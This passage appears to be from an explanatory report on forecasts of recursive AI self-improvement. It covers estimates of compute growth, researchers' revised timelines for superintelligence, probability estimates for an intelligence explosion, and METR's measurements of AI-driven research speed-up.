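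Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and say that AI systems improving AI could turn this steady growth into hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, there would be infinitely many doublings within two years. Real systems run into limits long before that, but Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when AI research will reach them.

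Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but in November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. When one reader objected that his forecast didn't match their daily experience of using AI at work, Patel agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models lack basic learning abilities, which limits them in ordinary jobs.

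In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while his opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. He also co-wrote the study that found returns to research (r) of 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish. On Eth and Davidson's assumptions, if AI research had the same returns, progress wouldn't accelerate by itself even after full automation.

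Some forecasters have recently underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, while METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and people with a strong forecasting record how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the forecasters. By METR's estimate, Anthropic has not yet reached that pace but is already much of the way there, with more than two years to go.
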